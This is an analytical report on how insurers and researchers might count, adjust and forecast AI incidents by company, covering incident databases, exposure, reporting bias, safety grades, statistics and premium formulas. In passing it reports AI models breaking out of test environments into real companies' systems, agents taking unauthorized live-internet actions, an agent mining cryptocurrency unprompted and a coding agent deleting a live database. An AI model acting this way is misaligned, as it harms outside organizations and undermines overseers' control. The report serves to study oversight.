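The largest merged collection comes from *Whose Risks Count?*, published in November 2026. The researchers first removed OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part. They then found records with similar wording and nearby dates, and used a language model to identify which ones described the same event. A lawsuit about an earlier harm counted as part of the original incident. In uncertain cases, the model kept records separate, because erasing an incident through a wrong merge would be worse than leaving a duplicate.

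This left 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. That is less than a third of the monitor's total in December, though part of the difference is due to three months of new entries.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, coded the type of harm, the victims and the organizations involved in every incident. Anthropic appears in the data, so this is a slight conflict of interest. A human coder checked 100 incidents, and their agreement with the model was 0.92 on a similar scale from chance to perfect. A smaller model also coded a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed more about who had provided a system (0.86 to 0.92) than about who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84), so counts by provider are probably more reliable. But high agreement only shows that two coders read the same articles the same way, and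 both will miss a company that the articles don't name.

The AI Incident Database often dates an incident months after the harm began, which complicates scoring a forecast of one year's incidents. The researchers dated the Instagram takeovers from April 17, when the harm began, while the database gives May 31. Where they knew both dates, the database's date was typically 117 days after the harm began, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days after. An incident that begins in 2027 can therefore appear under 2028 or 2029. An underwriter who scores a 2027 forecast in January 2028 will miss many incidents and should plan to score it again a year or two later.

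### Which companies appear most often

In an earlier version of MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, OpenAI and Meta had the most incidents, with 14% and 10% of those attributed to the ten most frequently reported developers. The developer was unknown for almost half of all reported incidents. The current version, described in the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 entries and comes with a warning that voluntary reporting biases the sample.

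The unknown half could easily change the order. A company that built the systems behind a quarter of those incidents would account for about 12% of the total, more than the tracker attributes to Meta. The gap may favor companies that publish their models' weights, because a scammer who runs a model on his own computer leaves no account to trace.

The shares also aren't adjusted for exposure. OpenAI's count rose dramatically in 2023, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Far more people were using its systems that year, whether or not the systems had become more dangerous. Suppose one company has a billion users and 50 recorded incidents, and another has 20 million users and 4 incidents. The larger company has 0.05 incidents per million users and the smaller one has 0.2, which makes the smaller one four times as risky per user.

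Aviation makes this correction routinely. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970 after adjusting for the miles passengers fly. AI has no equally obvious unit of use. Counting users may suit a chatbot, but counting tasks would be better for an agent that works for hours on its own. For an accident during testing, the relevant number is how many tests the company ran.

The OECD instead divides the number of incidents by the amount of AI news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents have been rising but their share of AI-related events has stayed stable, and the OECD now states on the monitor's website that the share has fallen. This adjusts for journalists' growing interest in AI but not for exposure. If newspapers published twice as many stories about product launches next year, the share would fall even with no change in the harm AI systems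 did.

Press attention can also inflate the count for one company. The OECD's programs add articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles may become a separate event. A failure that stays in the headlines for a month could therefore produce several entries, while an equally harmful failure at an obscure company might produce one or none. Press attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted the monitor's stories into 14 themes and found that some themes' share of coverage had grown while others' had shrunk. Coverage of a theme may fall because there is less harm, or only because editors have lost interest.

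### Those who look harder find more

Hospitals provide the clearest evidence of uneven detection. Surgery can cause blood clots in the veins, and American hospitals were judged partly on how many of their patients developed one. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria et al., 2013) compared clot rates at 2,786 hospitals with how often each hospital scanned patients for clots.

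| | Scans per 1,000 patients | Clots recorded per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of hospitals that scanned least | 32 | 5.0 |
| Quarter of hospitals that scanned most | 167 | 13.5 |

The clot rates already accounted for differences in patients' risk. Hospitals that more closely followed the rules for preventing clots had slightly higher recorded rates. A patient who chose a hospital for its low clot rate could have ended up at one that rarely looked for clots.

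The people who compile a database can have the same effect. In the summer of 2026, reports of faked videos around Kosovo's election led Daniel Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country or at a company. Although his search improved the database, it made comparisons between countries less reliable.

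### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each confirmed that their models had entered outside organizations' real computer systems during tests. The models were supposed to stay within a test environment or attack only fictional targets. These events look ideal for comparing the companies, because all four had the same kind of failure within a few months.

The number of incidents at each company depends on how they are counted. The AI Incident Database has three entries for Anthropic dated July 30, when the company began to disclose the incidents, which may have happened earlier. It has one entry each for the corresponding events at OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four incidents but leaves out another that the British government's testers reported, which the database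 lists under both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), an *Indian Express* article, reports that Google's models entered the systems of three companies, which an editor could reasonably record as one incident or three.

Press coverage differed even more. Each of the three Anthropic entries has 16 reports, the OpenAI entry has 12, and Meta's has 3. An underwriter who searched the news for an afternoon would probably have concluded that Anthropic had a far bigger problem than Meta.

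Anthropic may have more entries because it contained its models less well than the others, but it may also have run more of these tests, checked its logs more thoroughly, or divided its failures into more separate incidents. A developer that runs similar tests but never reads the logs will have no entries unless a victim complains. Hugging Face, the victim in OpenAI's case, detected and contained the intrusion, but a company with weaker defenses might not have.

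The disclosures show that containment failed at least once at each of the four companies. They are poor evidence of which company is most careless and no evidence that companies without disclosures are safer. An insurer could learn more by asking every developer how many test runs had a possible route to the internet and how many of those runs anyone has since checked. Dividing the number of failures by the number of checked runs would correct for much of the difference between developers in exposure and in checking effort.

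### Misuse, product faults and failures inside the developer

A single total also mixes events with different causes. Misuse is a person deliberately using AI to do harm, for example by cloning a voice to fake a kidnapping. A product fault is a released system doing its job badly. For example, Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) for February to April includes a report that a coding agent deleted a company's live database while working on something else. A failure inside the developer happens during its own training, testing or internal use of AI, and the test incidents belong in this third group.

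McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, separates accidents, misuse, and security incidents in which the AI system is the target, but the boundaries are not always clear. In his slides for the US standards agency NIST, misuse becomes a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. By this reasoning, whether a scam counts as the scammer's misuse or the company's failure depends partly on what the company tried to prevent. A company with no safeguards could therefore have fewer recorded failures than one whose safeguards sometimes break.

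Misuse makes up much of the public record. In the three months to July 2026, scams, influence operations and sexual images accounted for 64 of the 148 new entries in the AI Incident Database, while agents and cybersecurity accounted for 11. *Whose Risks Count?* matched 1,901 of its 9,001 incidents to securities filings. Misuse accounts for 43% of all the incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, partly because the sources named no organization as the provider or deployer in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents. The category for AI systems that fail or behave unsafely rises from 13% of all incidents to 30% of the matched ones. Testing indicators on identifiable companies therefore means testing them on a very different mix of incidents from the one in the full databases.

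The four simple indicators probably don't predict all of these equally well. Misuse likely depends on how many people use a model and how easily they can get around its safeguards, and probably has little to do with staff turnover. Release pace is more obviously connected to product faults. Security spending may help with failures inside the developer, but only if some of it goes toward containing the models. These are guesses about mechanisms, and nobody has tested them separately. If release pace predicted product faults well but had no connection with misuse, a test on the total number of incidents could easily miss the effect, because most of those incidents would be unrelated to release pace.

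Forecast users also care about different kinds of incident. An insurer covering a company's liability to its customers will want to predict product faults. An engineer choosing an employer may care more about failures inside the developer, which are the rarest kind in the public record and the easiest for a company to keep private.

### What compulsory reports will add

Compulsory reporting should uncover some incidents that no journalist would have found. California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

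The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents under a separate rule since August 2025.

These laws apply one definition to every company they cover, which the public databases can't do. Uneven detection is still a problem, because the California deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never looks for incidents has none to report.

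Outsiders will also see little of what the companies submit. Reports under the AI Act go to the authorities, not the public. California exempts its reports from public records requests, and from 2027 its emergency services office will publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. The summary could show whether critical incidents are becoming more common, but not which companies had them, so nobody outside the government could use it to test a prediction about a particular company.

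There may be very few reports in any case. Based on what the companies have disclosed, most of the 2026 test incidents would probably not have counted as critical safety incidents under California law. Nobody died or was injured, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases it reviewed. The law might therefore have produced no reports about the failures that most changed how people saw these companies' safety that year. An insurer can require broader reporting in its contracts, for example of every case in which a client's model leaves its test environment, even if it does no harm.

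## Testing predictors on a handful of companies

There is now enough data for a small direct test. The December 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* graded eight companies on evidence gathered up to November 8, 2025, and the AI Incident Database has since added entries for later events. Comparing the grades with those entries shows how to run such a test, but eight companies are far too few to decide whether grades or simple indicators predict incidents better.

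### Grades, indicators and later incidents

The scores in the table and the information on which companies had published a safety framework come from the Future of Life Institute. The retention figures are SignalFire's 2025 estimates. The last column counts database entries dated after November 8 whose titles link the company's conduct or its AI products to the event. These entries come from Atherton's roundups for November to January, February to April and May to July 2026.

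| Company | Score, December 2025 | Published safety framework | Staff still there after two years | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | Yes | 80% | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | Yes | 67% | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | Yes | 78% | 8 |
| xAI | 1.17 | Yes | no figure | 11 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | No | no figure | 0 |
| Meta | 1.10 | Yes | 64% | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | No | no figure | 1 |
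| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | No | no figure | 0 |

A column for security spending would be almost empty, and one for release pace would depend on what counts as a release.

Companies with better grades had more recorded incidents. A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

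For example, xAI is fourth by score and first by incidents, a difference of 3, which adds 9 to the sum when squared. Tied companies share the average of their places. The sum for all eight is 22.5, so the correlation is 1 − 135 ÷ 504, or 0.73, and a correction for ties lowers it to 0.72. Whether a company had published a safety framework predicts incidents even better. Every company that had published one had at least four later incidents, while the others had at most one each. An underwriter relying on this table would therefore charge more to companies with better grades and published frameworks.

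More likely, the table mostly measures which companies the English-language press covers. The three companies without a published framework are all Chinese, so whether a company is based in China would have separated them from the rest just as well. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral as an example of an incident very likely to reach a database. xAI's Grok replies to people in public on X, where journalists can see its mistakes, while most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Openness also raises both a company's grade and its incident count, because the index rewards sharing information and at least two of Anthropic's eight entries rest on Anthropic's own disclosures.

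### Weak cells in the table

Google's count depends on which parts of the business are included. It covers entries about Google's search summaries, which may have little to do with Google DeepMind's safety practices, but leaves out the robotaxi company Waymo, which has the same parent company. Adding Waymo's ten entries from the same period would raise the count from 8 to 18.

Anthropic's count includes a Chinese espionage campaign that used its Claude Code tool. The database dates the campaign November 13, 2025, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic detected it in September, before the grades' cutoff. The institute also lists Claude's alleged role in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The database has an entry for that strike, but the table leaves it out because the entry's title doesn't name Claude.

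DeepSeek's only entry is Anthropic's accusation that it and two other companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, which isn't a failure of DeepSeek's own models. Alibaba's count of zero is also doubtful, because the institute describes an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency during a training run, without being told to, until a firewall flagged it. No title in the three roundups mentions this incident, though it may have happened before November 8.

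The column also gives every incident the same weight. One xAI entry is for Grok's sexualized images on X. Researchers estimated that Grok made about 3 million of them in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 depicting children. Another is for Grok calling a genuine video of Israel's prime minister a deepfake. Counts can also be too high, because entries may share a cause. Three of xAI's 11 entries concern sexual images made with Grok. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that one product can generate many incidents, so incident counts are not counts of distinct failures.

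Finally, the incident counts in the table are still growing. The AI Incident Database's *Software developers* and *Anthropic* pages show entries added since for events in the same months, which raise Anthropic from 8 to 13, OpenAI from 8 to 11 and Google from 8 to 9. These figures increase the rank correlation from 0.72 to 0.86. But someone who updated the table from these pages alone would have searched harder for Anthropic's incidents than for Meta's. *Whose Risks Count?*, which covers a longer period and more databases, orders the companies differently again, linking OpenAI to more incidents than any company with US securities filings except Alphabet.

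### What chance can do with eight companies

Even if every cell were correct, some of the 40,320 possible orders of eight companies would resemble the order of the grades by luck. By the usual standard, a result counts as statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. With eight companies, that requires a rank correlation of at least about 0.74.

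Few predictors are that good. The formulas for predicting job performance, which are among the more successful in hiring research, had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome. If a simple indicator predicted AI incidents that well, a test on eight companies would fail to detect the relationship about four times in five. The retention column can't pass the test at all, because it has figures for only four companies. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, so the probability of getting a perfect match or a perfect reversal by chance is 2 in 24, or 8%.

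The framework column does pass the test. There are 56 ways to choose three companies out of eight, so the chance that the three without a framework would by luck be the three with the fewest incidents, or the three with the most, is 2 in 56, or 3.6%. Passing makes luck a less likely explanation, but uneven press coverage could still explain the result.

Comparing just two companies is no easier, because there are few incidents. Suppose two companies have equal exposure, and one has 2 incidents and the other 6. If both were equally dangerous, the eight incidents would be divided between them like eight tosses of a fair coin. Eight tosses split 6 to 2 or more unevenly 29% of the time, so the gap is weak evidence that the second company is more dangerous.

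| Incidents at the two companies | Total | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 29% |
| 4 and 12 | 16 | 8% |
| 5 and 15 | 20 | 4% |

A threefold difference therefore needs about 20 incidents in total to pass. Even if one company really is three times as dangerous, 20 incidents will split unevenly enough only about 62% of the time, and raising this to 80% takes about 30 incidents. The real requirement is higher, because incidents that share a cause, like the Grok images, carry less information than independent ones.

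The more indicators an analyst uses at once, the more easily they match the incident record by chance, and the less a match shows. When an analyst fits weights for k meaningless indicators to n companies, the formula explains k ÷ (n − 1) of the variation in incidents on average. Four columns of random numbers fitted to eight companies would explain 4 ÷ 7 of the variation, or 57%, and seven columns would normally explain all of it. A rule that weights every indicator equally avoids this problem if the underwriter decides beforehand whether each indicator raises or lowers the risk.

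Picking the result that best matches the incidents after seeing them is a subtler version of the same mistake. The index grades companies in six domains, so someone who looks for a match this way will usually find one. In December 2025, for example, the index gave xAI an F for current harms, the lowest grade of the eight companies in that domain, and xAI went on to have the most entries in the table. A defender of detailed assessment could reasonably cite this grade, but it is only one of six that could have matched.

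### Grades that already include the incidents

The July 2026 edition has a further problem because its new indicator, "Major Safety Incidents & Response", overlaps with the last column of the table. The indicator covers serious incidents that have become public and rates how each company responded. At least four of these incidents are also in the table, including Grok's sexualized images and the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account before the shooting but had not told the police.

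If the July scores replaced the December ones in the table, the rank correlation with incidents would fall from 0.72 to 0.33. Higher grades would be much less strongly associated with more incidents, mainly because xAI drops from fourth to seventh among these eight companies. But the reviewers knew about the Grok incident when they graded xAI, so part of the improvement may be hindsight.

Past incidents are a legitimate basis for predicting later ones, but a prediction should not be scored on events that helped produce it. A fair test of the July grades would count only incidents that began after June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, regardless of the dates listed in the database.

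Even then, the grades might do well only because companies with many incidents in one year tend to have many in the next. The test should therefore compare the grades with a forecast that uses only each company's earlier incidents and number of users. If the grades aren't more accurate than that forecast, the reviewers' other 36 indicators have added nothing to the prediction.

### Forecasts of the total

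Several researchers have forecast AI incidents, but they have mostly forecast how many there will be. A hackathon project from January 2026 used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, to predict the yearly number of incidents in the AI Incident Database. In simplified form, its model is

expected incidents = exp(a + b × year + c × years since 2021)

The last term applies only from 2021, when the number of recorded incidents began to rise faster. The model gives recent years extra weight, and a second model splits the total among types of risk. The forecast is a 6- to 11-fold rise by 2030, or growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years.

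The team withheld the counts for 2022 to 2024, fitted the model to earlier years and compared its predictions with what happened. It also compared the model with a forecast that extended the recent average. The model did much better than that forecast in 2024, when incidents surged, but didn't beat it every year. The test covers only three years, and the team also used the errors from those years to adjust the width of its forecast ranges.

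The database's growth since then looks broadly consistent with the forecast. Its editors added 101 entries from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026, a rise of 47% in nine months. But some of the newer entries cover old events that the editors had searched for, so this is only a rough check.

Other forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) extrapolated the OECD monitor's monthly totals, which had peaked at 844 in early 2024. It projects more than 2,500 incidents a month by 2030 in its worst case, and fewer than when the study appeared in its best case, which assumes strong regulation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a demonstration model that treats the data more carefully, adjusting for exposure and reporting delays and using Google search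 trends to separate changes in risk from changes in public attention.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that underreporting of incidents that have become routine distorts the totals in incident databases more than growing public attention does. A forecast could therefore match a database's total and still be lower than the true number of incidents.

Correctly predicting the total number of incidents would help an insurer set its overall price level. If a project has a 10% chance of at least one incident this year, and the expected number of incidents per project rises sixfold, the chance becomes about 47%. But the total gives no reason to charge one company more than another. It could rise sixfold without changing the companies' ranking, or it could rise because one company had many more incidents.

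Forecasting smaller units is also harder. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to predict how often people would report seeing each software vulnerability. A standard time-series model proved unreliable because most vulnerabilities had few sightings, and those came in bursts. Incidents at a single AI company have the same pattern.

### Getting more cases out of the same companies

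The Windows Vista study had thousands of cases from a single company because it compared pieces of software. A study of AI companies could likewise compare releases, customers' deployments or internal teams. Eight companies with six releases a year would provide 48 cases, though releases from the same company share its managers and habits, so they count for less than 48 independent ones:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

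Here n is the number of releases, m is the number per company, and r is how similar the outcomes of a company's releases are, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.3, the 48 releases give about as much information as 19 independent cases. Using several releases per company helps with indicators that differ between releases, such as the number of days outside testers had, but hardly helps with ownership, since a company's six releases all have the same owner.

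A test of a predictor must include cases in which nothing went wrong. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) uses work tasks as its cases and counts 482 occurrences of them across 214 incidents. It attributes 83% of workplace incidents to AI systems whose traits didn't match what workers wanted, for example a fast system where workers wanted one that explains itself. But it excludes every task that had no incident. If 83% of all workplace AI systems have such a mismatch, knowing that a system has one doesn't help predict whether it will cause an incident.

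More companies would help too. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) linked 320 incidents to 47 AI vendors while studying their policies on how outsiders should report security flaws. With 47 companies, a correlation of about 0.29 is statistically significant at the 5% level. It is also easy to look up whether a vendor has such a policy. The study compared the topics the policies cover with the kinds of incident. It didn't test whether the policies predict incidents, but somebody could extend it to do so. However, journalists cover smaller vendors less, so adding them makes the reporting of incidents more uneven.

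Comparing each company with itself over time, as researchers did with nursing homes, removes the effect of lasting differences in press coverage, such as the one between Meta and Z.ai. Eight companies observed for eight quarters provide 64 observations. But a company that starts checking its logs more thoroughly halfway through would still distort the result. This design suits a regulator who wants to know when a company is getting worse, and is less useful to an engineer choosing among three job offers who wants to know which company is safest now.

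Near misses are more common than disasters, so counting them gives larger numbers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can collect full data on their own incidents, but that outsiders can't analyze the data while it stays internal. If each company decides what to record, the one that records most diligently will again look the most dangerous.

Comparisons between companies are fairer when the same outside testers look for failures in all of their models than when they rely on press reports. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests in which AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. A proper comparison would also need the number of test runs for each model and the number of runs in which something went wrong, because one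 agent can take many unauthorized actions in a single run. The AI Incident Database records all 19 actions as a single incident.

### Settling the rules beforehand

Anyone who compiles a table like the one above has to decide whether Waymo belongs to Google, whether an accusation counts, and which date to use. Each choice is defensible but can change the ranking. Publishing the choices before the incidents happen keeps even an honest analyst from leaning toward a preferred answer.

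An underwriter could register a test in January 2027. The document would list the indicators, the sources of their values and whether each one raises or lowers the risk, and it would define an incident and the measure of exposure. It would also include three forecasts of each company's probability of an incident during 2027, one based on the indicators, one on the detailed grades and one on past incidents alone. The underwriter might forecast, for example, whether a named company will have at least one incident in 2027 in which its AI agent damages another organization's live systems. The underwriter would score all three sets of forecasts the same way, and score them again a year or two later, when more of the 2027 incidents have been added to the database.

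Eight forecasts a year will still accumulate slowly, so the underwriter needs something to rely on in the meantime. Estimates from other industries can provide a starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that studies elsewhere suggest companies with high staff turnover have 1.3 times as many incidents as those with low turnover, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.1. A comparison of AI companies with equal exposure then finds 6 incidents against 2, a ratio of 3, with a range of roughly 0.6 to 15. The combined estimate is a weighted average of the two logarithms:

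ln(combined ratio) = (w₁ × ln 1.3 + w₂ × ln 3) ÷ (w₁ + w₂)

Each weight is 1 divided by the square of the estimate's standard error, so a more precise estimate counts for more. With w₁ at about 16.5 and w₂ at 1.5, the combined ratio is 1.4, so the eight incidents barely change the estimate. If the AI companies had 15 incidents against 5, the combined ratio would be 1.5, and with 150 against 50 it would be 2.3.

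The hard part is deciding how much evidence from nursing homes or phone companies applies to AI developers. An underwriter who thinks the industries are very different should widen the starting range, which gives the starting estimate less weight. With a range of 0.4 to 4.2 around the same 1.3, the split of 6 and 2 would move the estimate to 1.7.

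## Combining indicators with assessments when companies respond to both

An underwriter can use simple indicators to decide which AI projects deserve a detailed assessment. How much this helps depends on how well the indicators work, how much a missed case costs, how many projects there are, and what companies do once a score affects their premiums. American companies' warnings about cybersecurity became less useful for predicting breaches after a regulator encouraged such warnings. In Gujarat, India, auditors whom factories chose and paid falsely reported 29% of pollution readings as within the legal limit.

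### Screening first, then assessing

Suppose that 10 of 100 AI projects are dangerous, meaning they will have a serious incident next year. An insurer can afford to assess 30 projects, and its assessors recognize 80% of the dangerous projects they examine. If the insurer picks 30 projects at random, they will include 3 dangerous ones on average, and the assessors will find 3 × 0.8, or 2.4. If the insurer screens all 100 with simple indicators, and the 30 projects with the worst scores include 7 of the 10 dangerous ones, the assessors will find 7 × 0.8, or 5.6. If they could assess all 100, they would find 8.

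The table varies the quality of the screen and assumes that each assessment costs $200,000.

| Dangerous projects among the 30 flagged | Found by assessing those 30 | Cost per dangerous project found among the 30 | Cost per dangerous project found among the other 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (no better than chance) | 2.4 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 5 | 4.0 | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 7 | 5.6 | $1.1 million | $5.8 million |
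| 9 | 7.2 | $0.8 million | $17.5 million |

How many projects the insurer should assess depends on how much it loses by missing a dangerous one and how many of those the screen catches. If the screen catches 7 of the 10 and each missed project would cost the insurer $3 million, it should assess only the 30 flagged projects, because finding each remaining dangerous project would cost $5.8 million. If a missed project would cost $10 million, the insurer should assess all 100 if it can raise the money, using the screen only to set the order. If a missed project would cost $1 million, even the flagged projects aren't worth assessing. With a screen that catches 9 of the 10, an insurer that would lose $10 million per missed project can stop after the 30 flagged ones.

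Screening all 100 projects at $500 each costs $50,000, a quarter of the price of one assessment. Even a weak screen that put 4 dangerous projects among the 30 would lead assessors to find an average of 0.8 more dangerous projects than random selection would. The screen would then pay for itself if each missed dangerous project cost more than $62,500.

Results from other industries fall at both ends of the table. The tenth of banks that Cole and Gunther's formula ranked worst contained 88% of the failures, which is better than the last row. The highest risk band of Intelligent Monitoring, about a quarter of English hospital trusts, contained 46% of those rated Inadequate, which is close to the second row. Nobody has tested the four AI indicators, but they are less directly connected to incidents than a bank's accounts are to its failure, so for now an underwriter should plan for a result closer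 to the hospitals'.

The calculation also assumes that assessors are equally good at recognizing danger in flagged and unflagged projects. But both the screen and the assessors may easily catch a badly neglected project and miss a well-run one with a single hidden fault. If assessors recognized 90% of the 7 flagged cases but only 57% of the other 3, they would find 6.3 among the 30 flagged projects and only 1.7 more by assessing the remaining 70. An insurer with money left over might then do better with a different kind of assessment on a few unflagged projects, such as testing the model instead of interviewing staff.

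### Few frontier companies, thousands of others

The nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* are few enough to assess every year, so simple indicators aren't needed to choose among them. They can instead show when an assessment may be out of date, as bank examiners' ratings were within three quarters. An underwriter could list in January the changes that would prompt another assessment, such as the head of security leaving or outside testers getting five days with a new model when they previously had thirty.

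The thresholds need to be strict. Four indicators at nine companies, checked every month, produce 432 readings a year. If each reading has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold for no important reason, the underwriter will get about 22 false alarms a year. At 1% it will get about 4. Even then, some alarms will be false, so the underwriter should first ask the company about an alarm and begin a new assessment only if the answer is unsatisfactory.

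Smaller developers, and businesses that use AI systems built by others, number in the thousands. A firm that pays $5,000 a year for its policy can't justify a $200,000 assessment, so most of these firms will only be screened. The four indicators also suit them poorly. For example, a dental practice with an AI receptionist doesn't release models, and if one of its three employees leaves, its turnover is 33%.

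*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that underwriters ask whether an AI system deals with customers, whether it only recommends actions or also carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. It also recommends asking who manages the firm's AI risks and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. A firm can answer most of these questions in minutes. But unlike a count of releases, the answers come from the applicant, who wants a low premium.

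### How insurers assess AI in 2026

Insurers often cover AI without assessing it. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), most of the risk from AI agents sits in ordinary cyber and liability policies that never mention AI, so nobody has priced it. Some insurers have started to exclude AI from those policies, while others sell separate cover with limits of up to $50 million. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) names Armilla AI, Munich Re's aiSure and AXA XL as sellers of cover for failures such as false or misleading output.

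An insurer that can't tell careful clients from careless ones has to charge them similar prices. Careful clients then find the policy too expensive and leave, and the insurer keeps the careless ones. This gives insurers a strong reason to assess applicants, and they have three main ways to do it.

Cyber insurers' cheapest source of information about an applicant is a questionnaire. Applicants often answer incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and the answers describe the firm on only one day of the year. Over the past decade, insurers have moved toward automated scans that evaluate an applicant's security from outside in minutes. The scans made it practical to cover more small firms, while insurers still examine large clients with complicated risks more closely by hand. The two-stage calculation also supports dividing firms this way.

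Thorough underwriting of AI agents is still mostly manual. A scan can detect an outdated server, but it can't easily detect whether an agent needs a person's approval before it sends a payment. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that insurers work with model providers, which know how much each client uses the models. Usage data would measure exposure much better than a client's revenue does.

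The third way is an audit with technical tests. Fortune (2025) reported that a new firm, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements, according to a guide from ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents and advised on the standard's voice requirements. Before ElevenLabs could insure its agents, they went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories.

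*Underwriting the Agent Economy* discloses that three of its authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC. A business that earns money from both certificates and insurance has mixed incentives. Easy tests sell more certificates, but whoever pays the claims loses money if the tests are too easy. Before relying on a certificate, an underwriter at another company should find out whether the issuer shares in the losses.

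Test results can go straight into a formula. In simplified form, the one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is

premium = cost per failure × probability of failure × amount of use × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the system's design, the client's industry, and the risk that many clients will have losses at once because they use the same model. Suppose a customer-service agent has 400,000 conversations a year, one in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs $20,000. The expected annual loss is 4 × $20,000, or $80,000. With no adjustments and a profit margin of 20%, the premium is $100,000.

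The probability is the hardest part to estimate. An agent that passed all of 5,835 tests could still have a true failure rate on such tests as high as about 1 in 2,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, 400,000 conversations would produce about 200 failures instead of 4. Ordinary customers are easier to handle than testers who are trying to break the system, so the failure rate with customers is probably much lower, but the tests can't show how much lower.

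Insurers have long combined detailed evidence with a fixed rule in other fields. An American rating system that goes back to 1915 scores towns from 0 to 105.5 on their ability to fight fires. Its inputs include the fire department's equipment and training and the local water supply, and property insurers use the score to set premiums. A related system collects more than 1,200 facts about how well towns enforce their building codes. A similar rating system for AI agents would provide a real example of a rule that combines a large amount of evidence, which is only hypothetical in the comparison of formulas and reviewers.

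Small clients may also provide the first good data for testing indicators. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes a policy that American businesses can buy from January 1, 2027. It pays for an "AI Incident", which includes cases where an AI tool exceeds its authorized scope, acts without a required approval or exposes data. Companies can protect their reputation by hiding incidents from journalists, but they have to tell their insurer to get paid, so claims should suffer less from underreporting than news stories do.

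If an insurer had 5,000 such clients and 2% of them made a claim each year, it would have 100 claims after one year. Cole and Gunther needed 50 to 100 bank failures to fit their formula. Insurers usually keep claims data to themselves, though, and the results might not apply to frontier companies.

### When everyone gives the same warning

Once an indicator affects premiums or inspections, companies have a reason to change it. The change can be harmless or even useful. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research finding that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. But companies can also change only what they report.

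In their annual reports, listed American companies describe the risks they face. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, examined whether the sections on cybersecurity predicted later incidents. Before the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission published guidance on cybersecurity disclosure in October 2011, whether a company mentioned cybersecurity risk at all was related to the incidents it later reported. After the guidance, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

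The guidance did not create a new rule. According to the Federal Register (2023), the staff observed that no existing requirement explicitly mentioned cybersecurity, but that several might still oblige companies to disclose cybersecurity risks. Li and colleagues think the guidance may have led companies to disclose these risks regardless of how exposed they were.

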